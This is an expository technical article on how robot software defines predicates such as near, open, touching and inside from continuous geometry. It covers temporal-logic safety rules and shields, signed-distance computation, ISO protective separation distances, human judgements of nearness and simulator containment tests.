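# Defining spatial and relational predicates such as near, holding and inside from continuous geometry

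## What does a robot compute when it says that something is near, held or inside?

In robotics, a predicate is a true-or-false statement about named things, such as near(gripper, person), holding(knife) or inside(cup, cupboard). Sensors provide only numbers, such as joint angles, positions, distances and contact forces. But people write safety rules in words, and the software that checks a robot's behaviour against those rules works with symbols that are either true or false. Some code therefore has to convert the numbers into true or false, and whoever writes it decides where the boundary between the two lies.

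### States, regions and labels

The basic measurement is an object's pose, which consists of three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. The state of a scene includes the pose of every object, the position of every joint (in doors and drawers as well as the robot's arm), and often speeds and forces. It also includes the contact state, which records what touches what and sometimes how hard. *iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of household tasks that stores each object's pose, the positions of any internal joints, a list of the objects in contact with it, and other properties such as temperature and wetness. A simulator can look these values up, while a real robot has to estimate them from cameras and joint sensors, with some error.

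The list is already 127 numbers long for a seven-joint arm and twenty loose objects on a counter, and every possible setting of those numbers is one point in a space of 127 dimensions. A predicate marks off a region of that space. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) treats a symbol as the name of both a test and the set of states that pass it. Its example, AtTable13, stands for all the states in which the robot counts as being at a particular table, and also for the classifier that the robot can run on its present state to check whether it is there. The "and" of two symbols is the overlap of their regions, and the "or" is the two regions taken together.

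When the X in the predicate DoorClosed(X) is replaced by a particular door, the result is a statement that is either true or false in every state. Logicians call such a statement an atomic proposition because formulas treat it as indivisible. Jetchev, Lang and Toussaint, in *Learning Grounded Relational Symbols from Continuous Data for Abstract Reasoning*, count KM + LM² truth values for M objects, K predicates about single objects and L predicates about pairs. With twenty objects, five single-object predicates and three pair predicates, that makes 1,300. Nobody defines each of these by hand, so one definition of "near" has to serve for all 400 pairs, the cup and the kettle as well as the gripper and the person, unless its author builds in a distinction.

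The labelling function takes a state and returns the set of all atomic propositions that are true in it. It is usually written L: X → 2^AP, where X is the state space, AP is the set of atomic propositions and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) identifies each proposition about the robot's state with a region, so that the proposition holds exactly when the state lies in the region. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, point out that the function divides the state space into cells. All states with the same label share a cell, and exchanging one for another does not change whether a formula is true.

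*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) notes that the contents of AP depend on what the system can observe and do. The propositions can involve more than the robot. For example, Tumova and colleagues mention the proposition that the robot is at a safe distance from a human, which can become false because the human moves, even if the robot stays still.

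### When is a door open?

The simulator's definition of "open" is a good first specimen, since it involves a single number. Li and colleagues count an object as open if any of its relevant joints has moved more than 5% of the way from its lower limit to its upper one. For a joint at position q, the condition is

q > q_lower + 0.05 × (q_upper − q_lower).

A cupboard door that swings from 0° to 90° is therefore open once it passes 4.5°, and a drawer with 40 cm of travel is open beyond 2 cm. People had to mark the relevant joints on each model, so that a microwave is open when its door is ajar and not when someone presses a button. Because one open joint is enough, a cabinet with two doors is open as soon as either door is.

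Nothing about a hinge makes 5% the right cut-off, and 3% or 10% would be equally usable. Konidaris and colleagues also use the example of a door, and call the distinction between open and closed "an invented abstraction" because the robot senses pixels, not a boundary between the two states or a need for one. A definition can still be good or bad for a given purpose. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tested robot planners on household constraints, including that a robot must close the fridge after opening it. Under the 5% definition, a robot could meet that requirement by leaving the fridge door up to 4° open. This would hardly matter for a cupboard full of plates, but it defeats the purpose of closing a fridge.

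Running the definition in reverse shows most clearly how much detail the label discards. Stanford's *open_state*, the code for the same predicate in the simulator's successor, OmniGibson, also contains a routine that opens an object on request. Unless the request is for fully open, the routine picks some of the relevant joints and sets each to a random position between its threshold and its open end. The same request can therefore leave a door barely open or almost fully open.

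In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked the general question of how symbols that a machine manipulates purely by their shape could mean anything beyond other symbols. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Jetchev and colleagues give a narrower, more practical answer for robots, which is that a predicate has no semantics by itself but acquires some when paired with a classifier that maps geometric features to true or false.

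### Rules over time

As a robot moves, the labelling function turns its sequence of states into a sequence of labels, called a trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for specifying which traces are acceptable. It has the logical connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and four operators about time. In the traces below, n stands for near(gripper, person) and h for holding(knife), and each pair of braces lists what is true at one moment.

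- G p, "always", requires p at every moment. G ¬n holds on {}, {h}, {h}, {}, … provided that n never turns up later.
- F p, "eventually", requires p now or at some later moment. F h holds on {}, {n}, {}, {h}, …
- X p, "next", requires p at the following moment. X h holds on {n}, {h}, … whatever comes after.
- p U q, "until", requires q at some moment and p at every moment before it. (¬h) U n holds on {}, {}, {n}, {h}, …

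These formulas can differ in meaning from the English they resemble. Yang and colleagues translate an instruction not to pick up the pie before the fish is in the fridge as ¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer). By the standard definition of U, that formula also requires the salmon to get to the freezer at some point, which the English does not, so a robot that never touches either item violates the formula. The order of the symbols matters as well. In a worked example, Tumova and colleagues want a robot to keep off an epoxy floor and print ¬G epoxy, which a robot satisfies by being off the epoxy just once. The formula for always keeping off it is G ¬epoxy.

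The meaning of "next" in X also depends on how someone builds the trace. Tumova and colleagues list several conventions, including adding an entry only when the label changes and reading the label at fixed intervals. Under the first, X refers to the next change, which might be an hour away, and under the second it refers to the next reading.

Some formulas are easier to enforce than others. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard notion of a safety formula, one whose violations can always be detected from a finite initial part of the trace. G ¬n is a safety formula because it is violated as soon as n is true. F h is not, because a robot that has never held a knife might still pick one up later.

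A shield enforces a safety formula by watching the actions a controller proposes and, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes it, overriding them only if the formula would otherwise be broken. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to robots and programs that learn by trial and error. In one arrangement, the shield reads the label of the current state and gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, the learner chooses first and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The shield also accounts for an action's later effects. Their example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds and may let in 2 litres a second. The top label begins above 99 litres, but the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93, because 6 more litres could take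 it past 99. Moving the label boundary would therefore change the level at which the shield intervenes.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that the sequence of labels and actions satisfies the formula as long as the environment behaves as the shield's model allows. The proof does not cover whether the labels match the world. If the labelling function places a person half a metre from where they are standing, the labels and actions can satisfy the formula while the knife is at that person's elbow. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume correct labels. Their monitor catches violations in advance given "perfect truth value functions", and in their simulated experiments they read the truth values from the simulator. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, also assume a known labelling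 function and remark that labels are readily available from simulators and perception systems. That is a sensible assumption in a paper about combining learned skills, and it seems fair for their example, "the light is on", but much less obviously so for "near".

### The kitchen arm

Take a robot arm that stands at a kitchen counter and has a two-fingered gripper. It chops vegetables and clears dishes while a person works beside it. It has one safety rule: always, if the gripper is near a person, it is not holding a knife. In LTL this reads

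G(near(gripper, person) → ¬holding(knife)).

An "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false, so the formula forbids just one of the four labels that two propositions allow. The arm may hold a knife with nobody near, be near the person without a knife, or do neither. It must never produce the label {near(gripper, person), holding(knife)}, or {n, h} for short. The states with that label form the overlap of the two regions. The trace {h}, {h}, {}, {n} obeys the rule. The trace {h}, {h}, {n, h} breaks it at the third moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it, which makes this a safety formula of the simplest kind.

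The arm can enter the forbidden region by carrying the knife towards the person, and a shield can block that movement. The arm can also end up there without moving, if the person leans across the counter for the salt. The shield can then only react, unless it has allowed for such a movement in advance. It could open the fingers and drop the knife, which would take the arm out of the forbidden region, but too late to undo the violation.

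Rules closely resembling this one appear in current work on robots that take instructions through language models. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) give the example "never touch a person while holding a knife", and prefer this conditional rule to a flat ban on touching people. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a set of test tasks for robot manipulation, includes the instruction to make sure that the knife is not too close to the human. A kitchen rule in *SayDo* (2026), another benchmark, forbids setting a pressurised, flammable aerosol on or near a source of heat, including a hob that "has just been on". The rule doesn't specify what distance counts as "near" or how recently the hob must have been on. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a language model is prompted to turn household safety requirements into LTL using only a fixed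 list of object states, among them OPEN, CLOSED, ON and OFF. The resulting formula doesn't define when an object counts as OPEN, so that definition must come from elsewhere.

The kitchen arm's formula consists of two predicates, three names of things and three logical symbols, with no distances, forces or shapes. Whoever writes the labelling function has to decide which parts of the gripper and the person to measure between, whether a blade that sticks out well past the fingers counts as part of the gripper, and whether fingers closed around a handle that is still lying on the board count as holding. If "near" begins at 30 cm for one arm and at a metre for another, the same formula will forbid different movements for each arm.

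## How is "near" measured, and where does its threshold come from?

A definition of near(gripper, person) needs a way to measure distance and a threshold to compare it with. Because a gripper and a person both take up space, a programmer has to choose which points to measure between, and different choices give different predicates even when the threshold stays the same.

### Centres and surfaces

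Measuring from centre to centre takes the least computation. Every pose already includes a position, so a program only has to subtract one position from the other and take the length of the result. But a centre doesn't show where the surface is. Suppose a person's position is the middle of their torso, and they reach 70 cm across a counter. A gripper 5 cm beyond their fingertips is then 75 cm away by this measure.

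Measuring between the closest points of the two surfaces avoids the problem. Pek, Schuppe and colleagues (2023), in *SpaTiaL*, built a language for specifying and monitoring robot tasks on distances of this kind. They treat each object as a convex shape, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For a pair of shapes A and B they define three quantities:

- The distance d(A, B) is the length of the shortest shift that brings the shapes into contact. It is zero if they already meet.
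- The penetration depth pd(A, B) is the length of the shortest shift that pulls overlapping shapes apart. It is zero if they do not overlap.
- The signed distance is sd(A, B) = d(A, B) − pd(A, B).

At most one of d and pd is above zero, so the signed distance equals the gap when the shapes are apart and minus the depth of overlap when they interpenetrate. For two balls it is simply the distance between the centres minus both radii. If each has a radius of 10 cm and the centres are 17 cm apart, the signed distance is −3 cm. The predicate closeTo compares this quantity with a threshold ε:

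closeTo(A, B) holds when sd(A, B) ≤ ε.

Computer models of a cup and a gripper can overlap, although the real objects don't, because position estimates contain errors and engineers sometimes enlarge the shapes on purpose. As long as ε is zero or more, any overlap counts as near, whether the program records the distance as 0 or −3 cm. The sign does matter for touching and enclosure, whose boundaries lie at zero or below.

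Pek and colleagues compute these distances with the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm (GJK), a standard tool for collision checking. GJK works on the Minkowski difference of two shapes A and B, the set of all vectors a − b with a in A and b in B. This set contains the origin if the shapes share a point; otherwise, its distance from the origin equals the gap between the shapes.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Let A be the interval from 0 to 10 and B the interval from 15 to 25. Subtracting points in B from points in A gives differences from −25 to −5. The difference closest to zero is −5, so the gap is 5. If B instead runs from 7 to 17, the differences run from −17 to 3. This range includes zero, and its nearer end is 3 away from zero, so the penetration depth is 3.

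GJK finds the set's furthest corner in one direction at a time, without building the whole set. Each step requires only the furthest corner of each shape, and GJK uses the corners found so far to get closer to the origin. For overlapping shapes, programmers usually add a second routine that searches for the nearest face. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of corners, so a robot can repeat the calculation at every sensor reading.

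Few things in a kitchen are convex, though, and people are not. Pek and colleagues suggest either wrapping an object in its convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched skin around it would take, or splitting it into convex pieces, such as two cylinders for a cup and three blocks for its handle. Hulls are simple, but they fill in hollows. The hull of a person reaching forward includes empty air below the arm, so a gripper there has a negative signed distance to someone it isn't touching. This makes the knife rule more cautious than it needs to be. Pieces are more accurate but take more computation, since the program has to find the smallest distance over all pairs. A gripper of 4 pieces and a person of 15 would require 60 runs of GJK per reading.

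### One name, two predicates

Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SpaTiaL*, train language models to turn English instructions into formulas in Pek and colleagues' language. When they introduce closeTo, they illustrate it with the score

ε − ‖p_i − p_j‖,

where p_i and p_j are the positions of the two objects and a positive score means that they are close. This is the centre-to-centre distance again, under the same name and with the same threshold symbol.

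Suppose two balls of radius 10 cm have a 5 cm gap between them, and ε is 10 cm. The signed distance is 5 cm, which is below the threshold, so the balls are near under Pek and colleagues' definition. Their centres are 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 cm apart, so their score in Luo and colleagues' illustration is −15 cm and they are not near.

The disagreement gets worse as the balls approach. When they touch, their centres are still 20 cm apart, so under the centre-distance version they would have to overlap by 10 cm before they counted as near. A rule that they must never be near each other would therefore permit a collision. Raising ε to 30 cm fixes the definition for this pair but makes it too loose for smaller objects. Two grapes of radius 1 cm would count as near with a gap of 28 cm between them. In general, the two versions agree on balls only if the centre-distance threshold exceeds the gap threshold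 by the sum of the radii, so it would have to change with the sizes of the balls.

Luo and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and refer readers to the original for the exact semantics, so it would be unfair to call this a fault in their system. Oddly, their formulas for "left of" and for enclosure do include the radii. Still, a definition can easily change when one paper restates another's. A monitor written from the illustration would accept every formula in the language but interpret some of them differently, and a reader couldn't detect the change from the formulas alone.

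### Fixed numbers and numbers that scale

The simplest threshold is a constant. In the household simulator iGibson 2.0, an object is within the agent's reach if it is at most 2 m away. Stanford's documentation page, *Extended States and Logic States*, gives the same 2 m for every object. That is more than twice the length of a human arm. It might suit a simulated agent that can step forward, but it would poorly describe what an arm bolted to a counter can reach.

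A constant threshold also ignores how strongly the everyday meaning of "near" depends on scale. A village 10 km from a city can be near it, while a cup 1 m from a kettle is hardly near it. The simulator's "next to" predicate partly accounts for scale by requiring the distance between the two objects' closest points to be less than a threshold proportional to their average size. It also requires the objects to be in the same horizontal plane.

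Suppose the constant of proportionality were one half. Two cups 8 cm across would count as next to each other up to a gap of 4 cm, and two cabinets 60 cm wide up to a gap of 30 cm. For a cup and a cabinet, the limit would be 17 cm. These limits seem sensible for tidying a kitchen.

They make much less sense for a knife rule. Because the threshold scales with size, a paring knife could come closer to a person than a carving knife could before the label changed, and either could come closer to a child than to an adult. The horizontal-plane condition is also a problem, because a blade held just above a hand resting on the counter may fail it. Stanford designed the predicate to describe arrangements of household objects, and its definition does not include harm.

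### The distance needed to stop

Factory safety engineers start from the harm. They work out how far apart a person and a robot must be for the robot to stop before the two can meet. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, calls this the protective separation distance. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the arrangement that uses it, the robot has to slow down or stop so that the actual distance never falls below the protective one. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the specification's formula as a sum of six terms:

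S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can move towards the robot between the measurement and the moment when the robot is still.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before the brakes begin to work.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, how far a part of the body can get into the monitored zone before the sensor registers it.
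- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) sets the person's speed at 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed in another standard, ISO 13855. It also assumes that the robot brakes with a constant deceleration a, so a robot moving at speed v stops in time v/a over a distance v²/2a.

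Suppose the kitchen arm is moving its gripper towards the person at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.3 s to stop. The person can walk for the whole 0.4 s, which makes S_h 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.05 m before it starts to brake and another 0.075 m while braking. If the intrusion distance is 10 cm, the error in the person's position is 5 cm and the error in the arm's is 1 cm, the protective separation distance is 0.925 m. The person's walking accounts for more than two thirds of it.

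A faster arm with the same brakes takes longer to stop, and the person can use the extra time to come closer:

| Speed of the arm | Time to stop after reacting | Person's travel (S_h) | Arm's travel (S_r + S_s) | Sensor and position allowances | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.16 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.64 m | 0.13 m | 0.16 m | 0.93 m |
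| 1.0 m/s | 0.60 s | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 0.16 m | 1.68 m |

If "near" means "closer than the protective separation distance", its threshold depends on the arm's speed, so two states with identical poses can have different labels if the arm is moving faster in one of them. The predicate still defines a region of the state space, but only if the state includes speeds. The threshold also increases as the arm's brakes weaken, even if the kitchen and the rule stay the same.

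The calculation also works in reverse, giving the highest speed that a given threshold allows. With the figures above, a threshold of 1 m is enough for speeds up to about 0.55 m/s. A threshold of 30 cm isn't enough for any speed, because the person can walk 16 cm during the arm's reaction time and the allowances add another 16 cm, for a total of 32 cm before counting the arm's own motion.

Because speed and distance trade off in this way, the formula gives a curve of acceptable pairs rather than a single threshold, and someone has to choose a point on it. Bajrami and colleagues treat this choice as a question of productivity. They studied two working factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors the floor around the robot. The robot slows down when a person enters the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner zone, called the protective field. A large protective field allows fast motion,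 but people walking past keep stepping into it, and the robot has to stop and restart each time. A small field causes fewer interruptions but requires a slower robot or harsher braking.

They use a camera to record where people walk over several shifts, then replay the paths against each candidate field. For each candidate, they count the stops it would have caused, calculate the speed it permits, and add up the time lost to both. Based on the results for one cell, they proposed shrinking the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. On the kitchen arm's figures, a cut of that size would lower the permitted speed from about 1.04 to 0.85 m/s. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average during the tests.

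In the method Bajrami and colleagues describe, every candidate field has to satisfy the stopping formula with the person approaching at 1.6 m/s, and the recordings of past behaviour only help to choose among the candidates that do. Using the recordings therefore doesn't put the first person to walk somewhere unusual at risk. The camera doesn't control the robot, and a safety engineer reviews the proposed field and puts it through the usual acceptance procedure. Even so, the two companies were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. Some of the thresholds on factory floors probably stay in use because changing them is a nuisance.

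### What the standards now require

The formula began in a supplementary document, ISO/TS 15066, and is now part of the main standard for industrial robot applications, ISO 10218-2. The International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of the main standard in February 2025, and ISO (2025) explains in the introduction that it includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L covers the separation distance. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow the annex too. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new texts in detail in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They report that Annex L now contains the formulas for the protective separation distance from ISO/TS 15066, and find that the new edition ties the method more explicitly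 to functional safety, the requirements on how reliably a safety function itself must work.

The maker of a home kitchen arm does not have to follow this standard. ISO excludes household consumer products and service robots in places open to the public from the standard's scope, and assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. A designer can still use the formula for a kitchen, but has to check whether its assumptions hold there.

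The specification, as reproduced by the compliance publisher Certifico, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and "any moving hazardous part of the robot system". This helps answer a question the kitchen rule left open, whether the blade counts as part of the gripper. The blade is hazardous and moves, so the measurement should start at its tip. If 20 cm of blade extends in front of the fingers, a person 92.5 cm from the tip is well over a metre from the fingers.

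The difficulty is the word "moving", because the formula ensures only that the arm has stopped by the time the person could reach it. A stationary gripper is mostly harmless, but a stationary knife can still cut someone who walks into it. To remove that danger, the arm would have to put the knife down before the person arrived. If that takes 2 s after the usual 0.1 s of reaction time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 3.4 m, which is more than the width of many kitchens. Everyone in such a kitchen would then count as near the arm, so it could never chop vegetables while someone was in the room. The designer would have to accept some risk or change the hazard itself, for example with a guard that closes over the blade.

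### How people use the word

People who put "near" into a rule presumably mean roughly what other English speakers mean by it, which psychologists have tried to measure. In a 1996 experiment by Logan and Sadler, people saw a picture with an O at the centre of an invisible seven-by-seven grid and an X in one of the other 48 cells. They rated how well "The X is near to the O" described the picture, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). *Spatial Prepositions in Context* (Costello and Kelleher, 2006) reprints the mean rating for every cell.

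The ratings in the table decline gradually, with no sudden drop that would identify a natural threshold. They average 8.0 for the four cells directly beside, above and below the O, 5.4 for the cells two steps away in the same directions, and 3.8 at three steps. The corner cells average 1.9, still above the bottom of the scale.

Imposing a threshold on the ratings produces strange results. If positions with a mean rating of at least 5 count as near, an X two steps to the left or right of the O is near, with ratings of 5.9 and 6.1, but an X two steps above or below it is not, with ratings of 4.97 and 4.78. Costello and Kelleher regard differences between directions as relatively unimportant for "near". That is reasonable when describing a gradual decline, but a threshold can turn even a small difference into opposite labels.

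Their own experiment tested whether a third object affects the judgement. Twelve people rated sentences such as "the circle is near the triangle" from 0 to 9 for 48 pictures. The first-named shape, the target, appeared in six different positions relative to the second, the landmark. In most pictures a third shape appeared in one of seven places, always equally far from the landmark. Ratings were lower with the third shape present, even when it was on the far side of the landmark from the target. They fell further when it was close to the target. Costello and Kelleher summarise the pattern in a formula for how near a target T seems to a landmark L when there is a distracting object D:

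prox(T, L) ≈ −dist(T, L) + dist(T, D).

Across the seven placements of the third shape, the distance to the landmark alone correlated with the average ratings at about 0.93, and the full formula at about 0.99. Each correlation is over just six points averaged from a dozen people, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the effect has other support. In three experiments reported in *Context Affects Scale Selection for Proximity Terms*, Burigo and Coventry also found that the third object's position changed how people rated "near" and "far". The third object there was exactly as far from the reference object as the object being described.

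*Nearness relations in environmental space* (Worboys, 2001) treats "near" as a vague relation and reports an experiment with human subjects on places too spread out to take in at a glance. *Computational Structure in Three-Valued Nearness Relations* (2001) also works from human judgements and analyses nearness as a relation with three values instead of two. LTL allows only two, so whoever writes the labelling function has to classify each doubtful case as either near or not near.

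### Why usage and stopping distance come apart

A labelling function that faithfully copied human usage would be dangerous in a shield. According to Costello and Kelleher's formula, setting a saucepan down beside a gripper holding a knife makes the gripper seem less near to the person, but it doesn't make the knife any safer. A definition meant for safety has to ignore the saucepan, even though a speaker might naturally take it into account.

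The protective separation distance depends on a robot arm's speed, its reaction time and the state of its brakes, which ordinary speakers have no reason to consider and a photograph doesn't show. A person 1.5 m from the arm in the table might well say that it isn't near them, yet at 1 m/s the arm needs 1.68 m. If the same arm were unplugged and left 10 cm from someone's elbow, everyone would agree that it was near, although it would have no stopping distance.

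The two ideas are somewhat related. Costello and Kelleher mention an observation from earlier linguistics work that "near" means something quite different for a bomb than for other objects of the same size, so speakers seem to use the word for greater distances when the object is dangerous. But they judge those distances intuitively, and there is no reason to expect them to match a calculation based on braking.

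One solution is to use two predicates, keeping near for instructions and adding something like within_stopping_distance for the safety rule. A single predicate would work poorly for one of these uses. For example, with the threshold at 93 cm, a robot asked to put the cup near the kettle could leave it 90 cm away and report that the task was complete.

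## How are "inside", "on" and "touching" computed?

The threshold for "near" has to come from outside geometry. "Touching" and "inside" need no threshold for idealised shapes, because a program only has to check whether two shapes share a point or whether one contains the other. These checks stop working when the program has only measured positions, or when the container is open at the top, as most kitchen containers are.

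### Eight relations between regions

The region connection calculus (RCC), which Randell, Cui and Cohn published in 1992, is a formal theory of how regions of space can relate to each other. It uses no coordinates or distances. It starts from a single relation, that two regions are connected, and defines the others from it. RCC-8 has eight relations, and any two regions stand in exactly one of them (Renz and Nebel, 1997). The last column below shows when each relation holds for a ball a of radius 3 cm and a ball b of radius 10 cm whose centres are a distance c apart.

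| Relation | Meaning | Holds for the two balls when |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected (DC) | a and b share no point | c > 13 cm |
| Externally connected (EC) | they touch but do not overlap | c = 13 cm |
| Partially overlapping (PO) | each has a part inside the other and a part outside it | 7 cm < c < 13 cm |
| Tangential proper part (TPP) | a is inside b and touches its boundary | c = 7 cm |
| Non-tangential proper part (NTPP) | a is inside b and clear of its boundary | c < 7 cm |
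| Inverse of TPP (TPPi) | b is inside a and touches its boundary | never, since b is larger |
| Inverse of NTPP (NTPPi) | b is inside a and clear of its boundary | never, since b is larger |
| Equal (EQ) | a and b are the same region | never, since their sizes differ |

Two rows contain an equals sign, so their relations hold only at an exact distance. If the small ball moves steadily towards the large one, it spends some time apart from it, overlapping it and inside it, but is externally connected to it only for an instant. The boundary between "apart" and "overlapping" has no thickness in the space of all states, so a measured distance almost never equals exactly 13 cm. A program that applied RCC-8 directly to measured poses would therefore classify nearly every cup on a counter as either hovering above it or sunk into it.

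This is awkward because gravity holds most objects in a kitchen in these relations. A cup standing on a counter is externally connected to it. A plate in a cupboard rests on the cupboard's floor, so it is a tangential proper part of the space inside.

### Touching with a tolerance

Pek and colleagues solve the problem by giving touching a thickness. In their language, built on signed distance (the gap between two shapes, with overlap counted as negative), two objects touch when

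−ε < sd(A, B) ≤ ε.

The value of ε depends on how accurate the measurements are. Suppose the error in the measured gap between a cup and a counter follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm. When the cup is standing on the counter, the program misses the contact in about one reading in 20 if ε is 2 mm, and about one in 370 if ε is 3 mm. But with the larger value, a cup held 3 mm above the counter also counts as touching it.

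The tolerance also means that overlapping and touching are not mutually exclusive, as relations are in RCC-8. Pek and colleagues define overlapping as a signed distance of zero or less, so a cup that appears to sink 1 mm into the counter is both overlapping it and touching it. If the apparent depth grows to 4 mm, the cup no longer counts as touching the counter, even though nothing has lifted it. For solid objects, the tolerance's lower limit mainly excludes impossible readings, and a designer might reasonably drop it.

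Simulators store the exact position of every object, but the contacts they compute can still be unreliable. *VLALagBench* (2026), a test of how delays affect robot controllers, counts two bodies as in contact when their contact distance is zero or less. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audited simulated contacts and found that one widely used set of ten tasks comes with 500 stored starting positions, all of which place objects partly inside the surface that supports them. The physics engine then throws the objects out at up to 1.38 m/s before the robot has moved. In another task, the engine reported a mug 242.8 mm deep in part of a microwave, while its own distance query gave 1.4 mm. Such errors were rare once the robot was acting, appearing in two of 400 episodes. Still, whether two objects count as touching can depend on which of the engine's functions a program calls.

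Contact can also be defined by force, at least for surfaces that have a force sensor, but this needs a threshold too. *ManipScope* (2026), which tests whether robots pick out the object they were told to, records what the robot touches first and compares thresholds of 0.1 and 1 newton (1 newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). In one successful trial, the robot brushed another object at about 0.3 N before taking hold of the target bottle with more than 1 N. The first recorded contact was therefore with the wrong object under the 0.1 N threshold, but with the bottle under the 1 N threshold.

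### What the inside of a mug is

A mug's material forms a wall, a base and a handle, and coffee in the mug is not inside any of them. If b is the region that the china occupies, then a pen standing in the mug is externally connected to b, and so is a pen leaning against the outside. "Inside" must therefore refer to another region, which the programmer has to supply.

The convex hull is the usual candidate, because a program can compute it from the shape alone. It also fills in hollows, which is a nuisance when measuring distances but useful here, because the hull then covers the mug's cavity. A horizontal line through any point in the cavity below the rim meets the wall on both sides. Both of those wall points belong to the mug, so the hull, being convex, contains everything between them, including the point in the cavity.

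However, the hull covers too much, including the hole in the handle and the air around it. *In and on* (Garrod, Ferrier and Campbell, 1999) describes how Cohn and colleagues extended RCC with convexity to draw finer distinctions. An insect in amber is topologically inside, because the amber surrounds it completely. A flower in a vase is only partly within the vase's hull. An island in an archipelago is within the hull of the whole group, but not within the hull of any one island. A "containable" inside, such as the space that holds tea in a teacup, differs from a "tunnel" inside, such as the hole in the cup's handle.

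The alternative is for a person to mark the cavity. Pek and colleagues model a cup as two cylinders, one of which represents its inside. They also allow "phantom objects", virtual shapes that match no physical object, as goal regions or forbidden ones. Programs can then test objects against the cavity as they would against any other shape.

### Three tests for "inside"

Suppose a mug has a cavity 10 cm deep and 8 cm across. Three published definitions give different answers about what is in it.

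Pek and colleagues require full enclosure, meaning that every point p of object A's hull satisfies sd(p, B) ≤ 0, where sd is the signed distance to the enclosing shape B. Both shapes are convex, so a program only needs to check the corners of a flat-faced object. The paper's robustness value is minus the largest of these signed distances. A 14 cm pen standing upright with its top 4 cm above the rim scores −4 cm and fails. A sugar cube lying on the bottom passes with a score of exactly zero, because its lower face lies on the boundary of the cavity. A millimetre of error in the wrong direction would make that label false, as it would for any object resting in a container, so in practice the enclosing shape needs some slack at the floor.

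The household simulator iGibson 2.0, from Stanford, counts an object as inside a container if two perpendicular axes through the object's centre of mass each hit the container in both directions. If even one axis does so, the centre lies in the container's hull, by the argument about the mug's wall, so the test is a stricter version of hull membership applied to one point. If the pen's weight is evenly spread, its centre of mass is 7 cm above the mug's base and 3 cm below the rim. Horizontal lines through that point hit the wall on the left and right and at the front and back, so the pen counts as inside.

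OmniGibson, the successor, tests a single point differently. In the June 2026 code, its *inside* predicate takes the smallest box that contains the object and has sides along the room's axes, then checks whether the centre of that box lies in the container's "fillable" volume, which people have marked on the model in advance. If that volume reaches the rim, the pen passes here too, as does an upright object shorter than 20 cm.

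A 24 cm ladle standing upright in the mug fails all three tests if its weight is evenly spread. Its centre is 12 cm up, 2 cm above the rim, and 14 cm of it sticks out. Yet anyone would say it is in the mug. A real ladle is heavier at the bottom, so its centre of mass could be below the rim, and it would then pass Stanford's test. It would still fail OmniGibson's, because the centre of its bounding box doesn't depend on where its weight is.

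A ladle in a mug usually leans. If this one leans from the bottom edge to the opposite rim, it crosses the rim 12.8 cm along its length, so its midpoint, at 12 cm, is inside the cavity, about 6 mm below the rim. Both single-point tests now return true, but a nudge that stood the ladle upright again would change the result to false.

| Object, treating the ladle as a thin straight rod | Every point in the cavity (Pek and colleagues) | Two axes through the centre of mass (Stanford) | Centre of the box in the marked volume (OmniGibson) | What people would probably say |
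|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar cube on the bottom | yes | yes | yes | in the mug |
| Pen, 14 cm, upright | no | yes | yes | in the mug |
| Ladle, 24 cm, upright | no | no | no | in the mug |
| Ladle, 24 cm, leaning on the rim | no | yes | yes | in the mug |
| Cork wedged in the handle | no | yes | no | in the handle |
| Pea under the upturned mug | yes | yes | yes | under the mug |

The cork passes Stanford's test because the handle lies above and below it, and the handle's outer edge and the mug's wall lie on either side. As documented, the same definition would count a cat sitting on the floor under the exact middle of a square table as inside the table, because the two diagonals each run from leg to leg. Marked volumes avoid both mistakes, but they require manual work on every container, and an object without one can never contain anything. OmniGibson's code stops with an error when it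 checks whether an apple is inside a cloth bag.

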